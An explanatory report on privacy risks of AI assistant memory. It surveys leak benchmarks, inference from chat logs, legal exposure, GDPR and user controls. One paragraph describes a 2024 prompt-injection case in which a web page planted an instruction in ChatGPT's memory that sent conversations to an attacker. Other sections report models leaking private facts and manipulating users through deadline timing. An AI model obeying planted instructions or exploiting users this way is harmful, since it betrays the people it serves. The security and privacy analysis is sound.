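A task memory contains nothing about Renata's character, but it records what she has to decide and when. On the evening of 27 March, the assistant knows that her application closes the next day. A company selling CV reviews could raise its price that night, and the assistant could tell her she has no time to compare companies. If she later has until Friday to answer a job offer, the assistant could wait until Saturday to mention a better-paid vacancy. These tricks would work whether or not she avoids conflict.

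Good timing may matter more than a well-matched message. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, the covert argument had about three times its average effect, 0.099 standard deviations, among people who'd had a natural opening for it in the 24 hours before the final survey. That comparison is weak because the researchers selected the group by what people did during the trial. But persuasion also faded in the experiments with debaters and canvassers. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An influence that fades is most useful just before a decision, and a task record often contains the date of that decision.

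A task record is useful to a manipulator only until its date passes, whereas a trait such as "avoids conflict" could help someone take advantage of Renata for years. Having both is probably worse than having either alone, since the trait suggests what to say to her and the deadline suggests when to say it. A ban on storing traits would still leave the deadlines and click counts available. A company that wants to prevent manipulation should therefore keep both kinds of entry away from the system that selects its adverts, and shouldn't reward its models for winning approval by exploiting what they remember.

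## What stored inferences expose about a person

Renata also gets migraines. She asks the assistant whether her new tablets could be disturbing her sleep, and it stores "Takes preventive medication for migraine." In May, she asks it to write to her manager to move a meeting. The draft explains that she has been having trouble with her migraine medication. That's true, and she supplied the information herself, but she did so to get advice about sleep, and sending the draft would tell her manager about it.

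Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity explains what went wrong here. People share information in a setting, such as a doctor's surgery or a job interview, and each setting has norms about who may tell what to whom. Whether it is appropriate to pass information on depends on who it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such as in confidence. Renata's doctor can send her prescription to a pharmacist, but sending the same prescription to her manager would violate her privacy.

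People who deal with a doctor and a bank separately don't have to do anything to keep the two apart. An assistant that helps with both keeps everything in one store, so it has to work out what to keep separate each time it writes. The entry about Renata's tablets makes this harder because it leaves out the setting in which she mentioned them.

### Messages written from memory

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models keep information from one setting out of another. The study used ten invented people with an average of 147 facts each, on subjects such as health, money, housing and legal trouble. A model received all of one person's facts as memories and wrote messages for about 46 purposes, to recipients such as a landlord or a bank's loan officer. A typical message needed about 7 of the facts, while 84 would have been inappropriate to include.

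GPT-5 labeled each fact from the viewpoints of three kinds of people, ranging from someone who guards their privacy closely to someone who hardly cares about it. The researchers kept a label only if all three viewpoints produced the same one. The test therefore covers fairly clear cases, but GPT-5 was also one of the models they tested.

The first results column below shows the share of facts that a model leaked at least once into a message where they didn't belong, over five attempts at each message. The second shows the average share of necessary facts that the messages included.

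| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

One message to a company's HR department included the case number of a divorce. Another, to a university's financial aid office, included the date a doctor had raised someone's dose of blood pressure medicine.

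These percentages don't mean that GPT-5 leaked something in a quarter of its messages. One attempt at a single task leaked only 0.1% of the facts, one attempt at each of 40 tasks leaked 9.6%, and five attempts at each brought the total to 25.1%. If a fact has probability p of leaking in each message, its chance of leaking at least once in n messages is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If every fact had been equally likely to leak in every message, five attempts would have raised the leak rate from 9.6% to about 40%. The actual increase was smaller, which suggests that GPT-5 leaked some facts repeatedly and others only by chance. Someone who has an assistant write hundreds of messages should expect a few leaks, even if a leak in any one message is unlikely.

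Models often chose the right subject but the wrong details. In messages to the financial aid office, GPT-5 included 82% of the necessary financial facts but also leaked 14% of those it should have left out. Telling it to put privacy first reduced the leaks but made it omit more necessary facts. Letting a smaller model reason before answering worked better, reducing leaks with almost no loss of necessary facts.

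Storing fewer facts also reduced leaks. In a test with five of the invented people, the researchers kept the number of necessary facts in memory constant and gradually added inappropriate ones. Leaks rose steadily, but the messages became no more complete. The extra facts were useful in other messages, so the result supports limiting which facts are available for each message at least as much as storing fewer facts overall.

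*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) criticizes the published dataset because much of it has no labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Some labels were probably left out deliberately, since the three viewpoints did not agree on nearly four in ten facts per message. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, but *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used the same test and found that further training for helpfulness can make a model share private memories more freely, for example by mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

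### Errands that reveal an illness or a debt

A task memory can expose a person just as badly. Renata's might contain "Grid operator post closes 28 March" and "Send resignation email after manager's holiday." Anyone at the hospital who read those two records would know that she was leaving and roughly when. They would learn much less from the inference "Avoids conflict." A colleague who saw a standing instruction to keep Tuesday and Friday afternoons free for the clinic could guess that something was seriously wrong, even though the instruction names no disease.

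Records that look harmless when the assistant writes them can together reveal a secret. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) invented 288 such cases for *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* In one, a user mentions a payment date. Other conversations link the date to a scheme with an uninformative name, and another shows that the scheme is for repaying overdue rent. No single conversation establishes that the user is in debt, so a rule that screens entries by subject, like Anthropic's, could easily miss the debt. The user later asks for a message to a letting office about changing the date, which doesn't need to mention the debt.

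The researchers tested six memory systems with a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B. They counted a case as a leak if at least two of three answers stated the whole secret (the person, service, place and date). The model leaked the secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases when given retrieved memories, compared with 22.9% when given the original conversations.

So storage didn't create the danger, and a model that reads the old chats may reveal more than one that reads notes about them. However, each system leaked between 1 and 15 secrets that the model didn't reveal when it read the full conversations, possibly because a short list of related notes makes a connection easier to see.

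Yang and colleagues tried several remedies on two of the systems. A stronger privacy instruction roughly halved the leaks in one and hardly changed them in the other. Removing the shared names and codes that connect records reduced the leak rates from 13.9% to 5.6% and from 11.1% to 1.4%, but the model refused about twice as many requests. The best remedy was a second model that had information about what the task permitted and checked each answer before it went out. It removed almost every leak. But the main model completed only about a fifth of its tasks even before these changes, so the exact rates are weak evidence about a leading assistant.

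### What storage adds to old chats

Storing an inference can expose a person more, even if a model could work out the same thing from old chats. The stored entry can outlast both the chat and the circumstances it describes. It's also quicker to find. Someone who borrows Renata's laptop for five minutes can read a one-page summary but not a year of conversations, although they could now ask the assistant to search those. And when an assistant inserts its whole memory into every prompt, a remark about tablets is in the prompt when it writes to her manager. A search of old chats for "moving a meeting" probably wouldn't have retrieved that remark.

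Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, compared chats and memory in data from 1,057 ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who had donated their full histories in February 2026. They used a language model, Llama 3.3, to find health information in the conversations and in the older kind of saved memory, which 766 of the users had, and to score each item for privacy risk.

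| | Conversations | Memory records |
|---|---|---|
| Number examined | 179,057 | 7,051 |
| Labelled as containing health information | 21.3% | 41.1% |
| Scored above "no risk" | about 21% | 18.3% |
| High or extreme risk | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Symptoms, as a share of the health information | 16.0% | 4.3% |
| Stigmatized conditions, as a share of the health information | 8.1% | 4.7% |

The third row contradicts the second, in which memory looks twice as revealing. The two rows should match, as they do for conversations, because a score of "no risk" was supposed to mean that an item contained no personal health data. For memory, most of the health labels went to details such as age or occupation, which the model apparently counted as health information and then scored as harmless.

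Zaman and Hoque conclude that memory amplifies the risk by turning passing symptoms into permanent traits, but their percentages don't support the claim that memory amplifies it. High-risk information was equally common in memory and in conversations, and symptoms and stigmatized conditions made up a smaller share in memory. There were 256 high-risk memory records and more than 6,500 high-risk conversations, so a user who cleared the memory would remove only a small part of what the account could reveal.

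The second part is more convincing, because these percentages don't measure how long information lasts. One memory, which the researchers disguised, describes a user with a dry cough and an evening fever. The cough may be gone in two weeks, but the record will still describe it in the present tense. The model also attributed any symptom to the user unless they said otherwise, so some of these illnesses belong to users' children or parents. ChatGPT might well make the same mistake when it writes a memory.

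The audit of 2,050 memories had searched only in English for requests to remember something. Zaman and Hoque searched in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings, and still found no such request for 95% of the records.

### What a model can infer after redaction

A company might try to make chats safe by removing whatever users say about who they are. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested this on the same 1,057 people. They had Llama 3.3 remove messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and then guess each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages. The first column of results below shows how often the model would have been right by always guessing the largest group.

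| Guess | Always the largest group | From the first 5% of messages | From the whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 43% | 59% | 81% |
| Gender | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| Age bracket | 40% | 43% | 52% |

Country was easy to infer, partly because most people in this group who write to ChatGPT in Portuguese are Brazilian. The paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers also removed place names, so those may have helped too. The gender results are less impressive than they look, since guessing "male" every time would have been right for two thirds of the group.

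The model's mistakes followed a pattern. It classified 165 of 360 women as men, but only 56 of 697 men as women. Its explanations showed that it took questions about Linux, programming or finance as signs of a man. It also took technical skill and fluent English as signs of a Westerner, and an interest in modern software as a sign of youth. It placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the correct age group.

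The model got the country wrong for about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis. Zaman and Garimella write that it mistook them for Americans or Britons, but that can explain only some of the roughly 140 mistakes, because the model guessed the United States or Britain only 113 times in the whole study.

For 212 of the Indian users, the researchers also had search and viewing histories from Google and YouTube. ChatGPT logs were the best source for guessing education, age and voting preference, while YouTube searches were better for religion. An assistant that combines chat, search and viewing histories, as Gemini can with the user's permission, may be able to infer more than it could from any one of them.

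These results come from raw chats, so a company can't prevent such inferences just by keeping no profile. People who fit the model's stereotypes lose some privacy, but storage matters more for the people the model gets wrong. If an assistant wrongly guesses that a software engineer in Karachi is a man in Texas, the mistake may affect only one answer. If it stores the guess, it may quote prices in dollars and recommend American suppliers for months.

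### Employers, courts and intruders

Renata might use an account that her hospital pays for. OpenAI and Anthropic let large business customers export their employees' conversations, mainly to meet legal and security requirements. A separate personal account would keep her employer from seeing her job search, but many people use one account for everything.

Courts can demand chats too. In May 2025, an American court ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted, as part of a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers. That duty ended in September, but the court later ordered the company to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Zaman and Garimella's results show how much can remain after such details are removed. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that attorney–client privilege didn't protect documents a defendant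 had created with Claude. None of these orders was about memory, but a stored summary of someone's life would let an opposing lawyer learn about them with much less reading.

A stored inference could be especially damaging in court. If Renata later sues the hospital for unfair treatment, its lawyers might quote an entry such as "prone to exaggerating problems at work", although she never wrote it and the assistant may have based it on one bad week. Her own messages would at least show what she said and in what circumstances.

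Attackers can add to an assistant's memory as well as read it. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a malicious web page could get ChatGPT to save an instruction in its memory. From then on, the Mac app sent the user's conversations to an attacker's server. OpenAI fixed that flaw. The planted memory worked like an explicit setting, so an assistant that stored only tasks and settings could have had the same problem.

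### When the company is sold

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, including some that pose as therapists or doctors. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its users' chats up for sale along with the platform. According to the California Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), the platform has more than 21 million American accounts, with more than 2.1 million registered to minors. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the leading bidder had offered $10 million for the platform and the user data, which is less than 50 cents per American account.

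The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected in November that the buyer wouldn't have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could resell the data without telling users. Character.AI had told users that it wouldn't sell their personal information, according to *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026). The company maintained that its privacy policy still protected them. At the states' urging, the court appointed an independent ombudsman to examine how the sale would affect users' privacy.

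Character.AI planned to hold an auction on 1 December if it received qualifying competing bids. As the states described the proposed terms, if someone had told a "therapist" character about suicidal thoughts, the new owner would receive that conversation and have no duty to delete it on request.

A buyer would mostly get raw conversations, which a language model could use to profile every user. A company that had never stored an inference would have had nearly the same data to sell. But the states' filing also mentions risk scores that Character.AI gave to users it had flagged. These are ready-made judgements about people, so a buyer could act on them without reading any chats or checking whether the scores were fair.

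### European law on inferences

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers much of what an assistant's memory does. It defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate someone, for example to analyse or predict their health, preferences, reliability or behaviour. An assistant that infers from three rewrites that a user "avoids conflict" fits that definition. Profiling is legal if the company has a valid ground for it, such as consent, and follows the law's general principles. Under those principles, the company must collect data for specific purposes, keep no more than those purposes require, and take reasonable steps to keep the data accurate. People also have a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects.

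Stricter rules apply to special categories of data, which include health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. A company may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

The EU's Court of Justice has held in several cases that information can belong to a special category, and so fall under stricter rules, even if it reveals the sensitive fact only indirectly. In 2022, it applied those rules to a Lithuanian law on publishing officials' declarations of interests, because naming someone's partner could reveal their sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, it applied them to data about visits to websites on sensitive subjects, whether or not the information revealed was correct and whether or not the company had been trying to obtain it. In 2024, it held that orders for non-prescription medicines from an online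 pharmacy were health data, even though the customer might have been buying them for someone else.

None of these cases was about an AI assistant, but their reasoning applies to much of what an assistant remembers. "Order more migraine tablets" is a task record much like the pharmacy order. If an assistant wrongly concludes that Renata is depressed, the company probably can't escape the stricter rules by pointing out that she isn't. It is hard to know where those rules should stop applying, because a good enough model can infer something sensitive from almost any detail. For example, a request for restaurants without pork might reflect religion, allergy or taste.

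Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019, before these rulings, that European law protected the data people hand over much better than the conclusions companies draw from it. The court had been inconsistent. In 2014, it held that the legal analysis in an immigrant's file wasn't personal data, so the applicant had no right to see it under data protection law. In 2017, it held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were personal data. Zaman and Garimella repeated the argument in 2026, writing that the GDPR offers "virtually no protection" against inferred data. That claim is now too strong for sensitive inferences but fairer for the rest, because a label like "avoids conflict" doesn't fall into any of the GDPR's special categories.

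Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a "right to reasonable inferences" to fill the gap. It would cover hard-to-verify inferences that invade someone's privacy or could damage their reputation. Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the company's purpose, and whether the method is accurate and statistically reliable. The person could then challenge the inference.

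Lawmakers have considered loosening the rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including an exception for special-category data that remains in an AI system despite the developer's efforts to keep it out. A leaked draft would have gone further by limiting the stricter rules to data that reveals a sensitive fact directly, which would have reversed much of what the court decided. The Commission dropped that idea before publishing the proposal. In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, warned in January 2026 that AI agents might unintentionally infer special-category data, and that personal assistants gather a great deal of personal information in one place.

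"Avoids conflict" would have trouble passing Wachter and Mittelstadt's test. The company could argue that Renata's rewrites are an acceptable basis for the inference and that her attitude to conflict is relevant to drafting emails, but it couldn't show that three rewrites of one message reliably measure that attitude. The test wouldn't apply to "Send resignation email after manager's holiday", because that record isn't an inference. Yet that record is more dangerous to Renata until she resigns, and only limits on where the assistant uses it and who can read it would protect her.

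## Letting people see, correct and delete what is stored

Renata can't correct an entry or limit its use unless she knows it exists. Designers of teaching software faced this problem in the 1990s, because their programs chose lessons using a model of the student that the student usually couldn't see. Judy Kay, in *Learner Control* (2001), argued that it was inconsistent to ask students to take responsibility for their learning while a system they couldn't understand managed it. She wanted models to be scrutable, meaning that people could see what the system had concluded about them and why. They could then correct mistakes, and programmers would be more accountable for the models because the people described in them could read them.

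*Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (Kay, 2001) gives the example of Jane, whose electronic newspaper shows her news about Flipper, the film dolphin. If it does so because she once rated several Flipper films highly and ordered others online, she should be able to find that out. Kay's user models kept every piece of evidence with its source and worked out a conclusion only when a program needed one, so deleting the evidence also changed the conclusion. If Renata deleted her resignation email from a memory built this way, there would be no evidence left for "avoids conflict".

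Few people used such tools, though. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* reports on Tutor, a teaching program from Kay's university that adapted its pages to each student. Of the 113 students who registered for the first version, 29% explored how it adapted to them, and 27% of those, about nine people, checked what it had included or left out. A later version had a link on each adapted page labeled "How was this page adapted to you?", but three of the five people who tested it needed help to find the link. Most of the testers understood the explanation once they reached it, but their profile was only their answers to eight questions, and ChatGPT's memory is much harder to explain.

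People who can see a system's model of them don't always correct it well. When one researcher planted errors in models of students, most students fixed the false claims that they misunderstood something, but none properly fixed the false claims about what they knew. In another experiment, many students were less comfortable editing their model directly than when the program had the final say.

### Profiles written in plain language

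Recommender systems usually describe each user with a list of numbers that the user couldn't interpret. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) proposed using a short text instead. One program would write the text from the user's past ratings, the user could edit it, and a second program would make recommendations from the text alone.

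In their invented example, a user likes *The Shawshank Redemption* and dislikes *Memento*, among other films. The program writes that the user likes films about prison and doesn't like complicated ones. The user deletes both claims and adds that they dislike violence unless the cinematography is great, and that they have already seen every Pixar film.

The second program receives only the text, so the user can read all the information it has about them. A longer profile can be more accurate, but fewer people will read it. The program may also interpret words differently from the user. Radlinski and colleagues note that people who edited their profiles in early document-filtering systems didn't get better results, although those profiles consisted of keywords and language models may handle edits better.

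### Whether the buttons work

In 2022, Mozilla tested YouTube's feedback buttons with nearly 23,000 volunteers. When a volunteer rejected a video, a browser extension sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, for comparison, none. The researchers then counted how many similar videos YouTube recommended. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of the unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" prevented 12%, and "Not interested" prevented 11%.

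Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick got a very different result in 2024. They had automated accounts watch many videos on one topic and then try to clear it from their recommendations. Repeatedly clicking "Not interested" removed 88% of the topic's videos from the home page on average. These accounts gave YouTube a much clearer signal than a real person with mixed interests who clicks the button occasionally. That may explain much of the difference. The researchers also surveyed 300 American users, and 44% didn't know the button existed.

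A similar test for an assistant would be to delete an entry and check whether later answers change. Reading the settings page isn't enough, because the assistant may have the same information from another source.

### What ChatGPT and Claude show and delete

OpenAI and Anthropic both let users read, correct and delete memories, but their help pages describe important differences.

| | ChatGPT | Claude, current memory | Claude, older summary |
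|---|---|---|---|
| Does the memory page show everything the assistant can use? | No, the summary can omit details | It lists every saved topic, but Claude can also search old chats on paid plans | It shows the whole summary, but Claude can also search old chats on paid plans |
| Does an answer show that memory shaped it? | "Sources" may appear below it, but may be incomplete | Claude cites past chats it refers to | Claude cites past chats it refers to |
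| What happens to a memory when the user deletes its source chat? | A separate saved memory stays | The entry stays | Claude removes the chat's content from the summary within 24 hours |

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's summary can leave out less relevant details and any from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually, so a user who doesn't see "avoids conflict" there can't be sure that ChatGPT hasn't stored it. Users can also ask ChatGPT what it remembers, but this is a weak check because a language model's account of why it gave an answer is often unreliable.

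Claude's list of topics is more complete, but Anthropic describes citations in its answers only for past chats, not for saved topics. If a saved entry leads Claude to write Renata a gentle email, she may have no sign that it did. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a study of a companion agent, recommends showing each entry's source conversation and dates, and linking answers to the memories they used.

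The older version of Claude's memory better suited people who expect a deleted chat to be gone. With the current version, Renata could delete the chat about her resignation and still have an entry drawn from it, without the conversation that could show whether the entry was fair. Keeping entries does prevent people who tidy up old chats from losing their settings by accident. But a user who deletes an embarrassing chat probably wants the entry gone too, so Claude could ask whether to delete it.

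OpenAI tells users who want to remove something from ChatGPT to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, and to check the summary, other chats (including archived ones), files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces references to a subject without deleting the source. Users can also delete everything in the summary and turn memory off, but this leaves their chats in place. If they turn memory back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats, so an inference Renata deleted could come back.

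The change from a list to a summary has also made explicit settings harder for some people to manage. One user writes in the OpenAI forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories* that they had used saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer". A list suits that purpose because each instruction stays as written until someone changes it, whereas ChatGPT keeps rewriting the summary.

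### Guesses that nobody wrote down

Deleting every stored entry still wouldn't stop a model from forming a picture of the user during a conversation. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, made such a picture visible. They used LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model that represents text internally as long lists of numbers. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to estimate the user's age, gender, education and social class from those numbers:

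p = σ(x · θ)

Here x is the model's internal state after it reads the conversation, θ is a list of learned weights, and σ turns the result into a probability. To change the model's picture of the user, the researchers added a multiple of another learned list, v, to the internal state:

x′ = x + Nv

where N sets the strength of the change. This altered the answers, so the probes weren't just picking up traces that the model ignored. In one test, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers set the user's social class to "low", it said there were no direct flights.

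Nineteen people then used a dashboard that showed these guesses and let users change them. After six exchanges, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average, compared with at least 94% on the machine-written conversations used to develop the probes. Across all exchanges, the guesses were more accurate for men (70%) than for women (59%). One participant asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, set his social class to "low", and got an eight-day trip instead.

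The participants were few and mostly highly educated, the model is old, and the probes covered demographics rather than traits such as avoiding conflict. Still, the model made its guesses without any stored memory. The guesses disappear when the conversation ends, but a model that rereads the same chats can make them again. The help pages for ChatGPT and Claude describe no control over these guesses.

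### How people react to inferences from their own chats

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer about them. Their program read parts of up to 100 recent conversations per person, about 208 messages on average. One model extracted facts, and a stronger one drew conclusions from them. The program produced about 411 inferences per person, nearly two per message.

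The inferences fell into six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. In each category, participants picked one inference that stood out to them, and the program added the one it ranked as most sensitive among the rest. Each participant rated 12 inferences, except one who had only 11, which gave 215 ratings in total.

People were more curious than upset. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and they rated 77% of the inferences as accurate. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Comfort was lowest, at 1.74, for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising. The researchers matched the main problems to different controls:

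| Problem | Inferences | Suggested control |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate and uncomfortable | 22 | Correct or withdraw it |
| Accurate but uncomfortable | 15 | Keep it, but restrict its use |
| Accurate, but not useful for the system to know | 23 | Restrict it or let it expire |

The last two groups can overlap. A single delete button would suit all three groups poorly, because some participants didn't mind an accurate inference existing as long as others couldn't use it. Participants rated their comfort at 3.75 for the AI company using an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 for advertisers using it, and 2.34 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. They were also less comfortable with the company using inferences about relationships (3.11) than about interests (4.17).

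The participants were Americans, mostly young and familiar with AI, so the averages may not hold for other people. The researchers' program made the inferences, and ChatGPT may draw or keep different ones. Reading an inference in a study is also less upsetting than discovering that it has been shaping the advice you receive for months.

### How to dispute "avoids conflict"

Renata can show that a closing date is wrong by pointing to the advert, but the entry "avoids conflict" is harder to disprove. She can describe a furious argument with her landlord, but people who avoid conflict sometimes argue too. If she objects politely, that might even look like more evidence for the entry.

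How much the argument should count depends on the evidence behind the entry. Suppose 60% of people who avoid conflict would soften a resignation email, compared with 40% of other people. Softening it then multiplies the odds that Renata avoids conflict by 60/40, or 1.5. If the percentages are reversed for arguing with a landlord, the argument multiplies the odds by 40/60, which cancels the effect of the email. But if the system treated her three rewrites as three independent pieces of evidence, it would multiply the odds by 1.5³, or about 3.4, and the argument would only reduce that to 2.25. Neither Renata nor the assistant can do this calculation if the store contains only the sentence "avoids conflict".

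Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues often disputed the evidence rather than the conclusion. One objected to a supposed habit by saying, "I only asked you one time." Another was recorded as interested in acting after brainstorming for a course. In other cases, the program had treated a pasted job description as a fact about the user, or someone else had been using a shared account. Renata may not be able to prove that she doesn't avoid conflict, but she can explain that she softened the email because she needed a reference. A disposition is much easier to contest in this way if the assistant shows her the email it came from.

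Renata shouldn't need to prove anything to get an entry deleted, though. Some teaching programs made students argue for changes because students can misjudge what they know, and a wrong model would lead to the wrong lesson. Mr Collins, a language-teaching program from the 1990s, let the student and the system challenge each other's assessments of what the student knew, and kept both if they still differed. An assistant has less reason to require an argument, because if it gives Renata a blunter draft than she wants, she can ask for a gentler one.

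Some entries about work are also hard to dispute. To challenge "This project favours speed over tests", a programmer would need to see the week of skipped tests it was based on.

### Can a stored inference wrong someone?

The philosopher Rima Basu argues that a belief can wrong the person it is about, whatever the believer does with it. In an example from her work with Mark Schroeder, someone who has been sober for eight months comes home from a reception smelling of wine because a guest spilled some on their sleeve. They can see in their spouse's eyes that she thinks they have been drinking. She has some evidence and hasn't accused them of anything, but they may still feel she owes them an apology for what she believes. If people owe apologies for wrongs, this suggests the belief itself can be one. Basu argues that this is because we care how others think of us, and they owe us more than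 a prediction based on what people like us usually do.

One difficulty is that beliefs should follow the evidence, even when the truth is unflattering. Basu and Schroeder respond that a belief needs more evidence when it could wrong someone. On this view, the smell of wine isn't enough for the spouse to conclude that her partner has relapsed.

Critics such as David Enoch and Levi Spectre deny that beliefs wrong anyone. They can say the wrong lies in related conduct, such as jumping to a conclusion, failing to ask, or treating the person coldly afterwards. The dashboard study shows how hard it is to separate a belief from the conduct around it. One woman felt "a little offended" at not being understood, but she also got better answers when she told the model she was a man. Her complaint could have been about what the model inferred about her, the worse answers it gave her, or both.

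"Avoids conflict" is a sentence in a file that perhaps no employee has read, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs, so the entry may not be anyone's belief. If it isn't, Basu's argument doesn't apply to it directly. But the critics' reply does little to excuse the company, because the company chooses to have its software write, keep and use the entry, and ordinary moral standards apply to those choices.

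Basu and Schroeder's point about evidence also works as a rule for what to store, even if you reject the rest of their argument. An assistant could reasonably store "likes Nirvana" after a single request for similar bands, but it would need far more evidence than one bad week to store "prone to exaggerating problems at work".

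## Asking, waiting and inferring only when needed

Three gentle rewrites are too little evidence to store "avoids conflict" in Renata's profile, but they are a good hint about the tone she will want in her next email to the same manager. Several recent designs use hints like this without turning them into a permanent description. A system can leave the evidence where it is and interpret it only when a request calls for it, keep a guess out of the profile until more evidence arrives, or ask the user.

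### Inferring at the moment of use

Wang and colleagues' QUMem, which links each entry to its source, works out a new picture of the user for every request. In preparation, a small model checks whether each user message continues the same event as the one before. When the event ends, a larger model reads the whole episode three times, once for facts, once for preferences and once for general tendencies.

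When a request arrives, a language model lists the information it needs about the user and why. It then writes search queries for each item and chooses which of the three stores to search. From the results, it writes a short "user state" containing the relevant facts in order, how the relevant preferences have changed, and which tendencies apply. The answering model receives this state along with the request. If Renata asks for help with a job offer, the state might cover which job it is and how she has written to employers before, but it wouldn't need to include her migraine tablets.

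On PersonaMem, a four-option multiple-choice test, QUMem answered 61.0% of questions correctly with GPT-4o-mini, against 53.0% for Mem0. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the scores were 70.6% and 63.3%. Removing the steps that QUMem runs when a request arrives lowered its GPT-4o-mini score to 54.5%, so most of its lead seems to come from interpreting the evidence at that point. Acting on the inferences was much harder. On KnowU-Bench, where an agent carries out personalized tasks on a phone, QUMem succeeded 17.4% of the time and Mem0 12.8%.

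QUMem also used less than a fifth as much model text as Mem0 to build its memory. That figure excludes the extra steps for each request, which could offset some of the reduction for people who make many requests.

The system still stores some conclusions about the person's tendencies. A stricter version would store only facts and stated preferences, and infer tendencies when it needed them. The published component tests remove whole stages, not just the stored tendencies, so they don't show how much those tendencies contribute.

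A serious drawback of inference at use is that the user can't see it. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) gave models 20 questions in which the user faced a choice with real trade-offs. With neutral memories, at most 3% of answers told the user which option to take without explaining the trade-off. With a stored preference for short answers, the share ranged from 3% to 38%, and users had no sign of why they were given a decision when they had asked for brevity. Memories that described only a trait had less effect, at 10% or below, so hidden influence isn't limited to memories that model the person.

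Because QUMem's user state is text, a product could show it next to the answer. Renata could then see "Assumed you want to accept without negotiating" and object before sending anything.

The other drawback is that the system has to keep the evidence. In the donated ChatGPT histories, old chats contained far more high-risk information than memory records did. A company that kept a one-page profile and deleted the chats would have far less to leak, sell or hand to a court, though no one, including Renata, could then check the profile. Assistants usually keep old chats anyway so that users can reread them, and in that case inferring only when needed adds little to what is stored. If a user wants old chats deleted, the system could keep only the few sentences that support a current entry and delete them when the entry expires.

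### Holding a guess back

Suppose a fantasy fan gives a fantasy drawing guide three stars out of five. They may be losing interest in fantasy, or they may not like drawing guides. Kim, Shah and Wang (2026), in *Not Yet in the Profile*, found that low ratings in a genre the user usually rates highly made up 6.3% of the book ratings they studied. After 64% of those low ratings, the user gave the same genre four stars or more within the next ten ratings. A system that recorded a loss of interest after every such rating would usually be too hasty, but it would miss real changes if it ignored them all.

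The UAPM system divides its information about a user into three parts. The Profile holds well-supported claims, each marked as general or as limited to certain situations. The Buffer holds unresolved guesses, with the evidence for and against them and what would settle them. The Rulebook holds rules for interpreting this particular user, such as how many consistent ratings justify a change to the Profile.

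At each step, an answering model predicts what the user will do, using only the Profile. A second model, the manager, then uses what the user did to update all three parts. It can add, edit or delete entries, or promote a guess from the Buffer to the Profile. Because the answering model doesn't use the Buffer, a wrong guess there can't directly distort an answer.

For Renata, a Buffer entry might read "She may avoid conflict, or she may have needed a reference from this manager. Check how she writes to someone she doesn't depend on." Her argument with the landlord would then count as evidence against the first guess, and the memory manager would have a reason to drop it.

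Kim and colleagues tested UAPM on recorded book ratings, movie tags and questions from online forums. The table shows its average error in stars, its accuracy at predicting tags, and the score, out of 1, that a language model gave its written answers.

| System | Book ratings (lower is better) | Movie tags | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best competitor with an equally short profile | 0.594 | 50.6% | 0.402 |
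| UAPM without the Buffer or Rulebook | 0.596 | 48.2% | 0.383 |
| UAPM without the Buffer | 0.590 | 48.6% | 0.390 |
| UAPM | 0.580 | 53.1% | 0.416 |
| The user's whole history, with no profile | 0.571 | 51.9% | 0.443 |

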